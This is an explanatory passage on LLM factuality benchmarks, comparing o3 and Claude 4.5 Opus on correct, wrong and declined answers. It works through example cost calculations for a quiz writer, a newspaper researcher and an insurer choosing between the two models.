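The main model scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is Claude on Search, and it disappears if Sonnet's lower published score is correct. Some of the other differences are too small to be certain, but the overall pattern is clear. A customer who has already chosen a company and is only deciding whether to pay for the larger model can learn a good deal from one score.

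This doesn't extend to comparisons between companies. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had lower hallucination rates than Claude Opus 4.5 in law, research and medical guidelines, but a higher rate in code. It also doesn't always hold for successive models from one company, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding. Most of these comparisons concern the quality of answers rather than abstention. In AbstentionBench, the three sizes of Llama 3.1 were almost equally likely to abstain when a question had no answer.

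### Choosing between two models

o3 has a slightly higher FACTS Score than Claude 4.5 Opus. The following table gives the separate scores. Wrong answers are those left after subtracting the correct and declined ones. Some of the detailed results differ from the combined table by a tenth of a point.

| Test and result | o3 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric, correct | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Parametric, wrong | 41.1% | 55.5% |
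| Search, correct | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Search, wrong | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Grounding, replies that pass | 36.2% | 62.1% |

Suppose three people have to choose between these models. Both are now out of date, but the same method works for newer ones.

A quiz writer wants a quick list of ideas and uses a model with its search tool switched off. She will check every answer before the quiz, so a wrong one would do almost no harm. For her, o3 is the better choice because it would give 57 usable answers to 100 questions like those in the test, compared with about 31 from Opus. If she didn't intend to check, and a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, o3 would score −66 and Opus −136, so she would be better off using neither.

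Suppose a newspaper researcher looks up facts with a search tool. Because the paper has to print a correction if a fact is wrong, he gives a model one point for each correct answer and subtracts three for each wrong one. The scores are 74.8 − 3 × 17.9 = 21 for o3 and 73.2 − 3 × 9.9 = 44 for Opus, so he should choose Opus. The two models find almost the same number of correct answers, but Opus declines more often when it would otherwise be wrong. It is the better choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of a point.

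Suppose an insurer wants a model to explain policy documents to customers, and an employee will correct each reply before sending it. If a failed reply takes ten minutes to fix, Opus would save more than four hours for every 100 replies, because about 26 fewer would fail than with the other model. The saving is uncertain because the judges sometimes reject grounded replies, and the insurer's policies may be longer than the test documents. About 38% of Opus's replies failed, and the score doesn't measure how many of those would have misled a customer, so the insurer should have someone read a sample of a model's replies to real questions before letting it reply unchecked.
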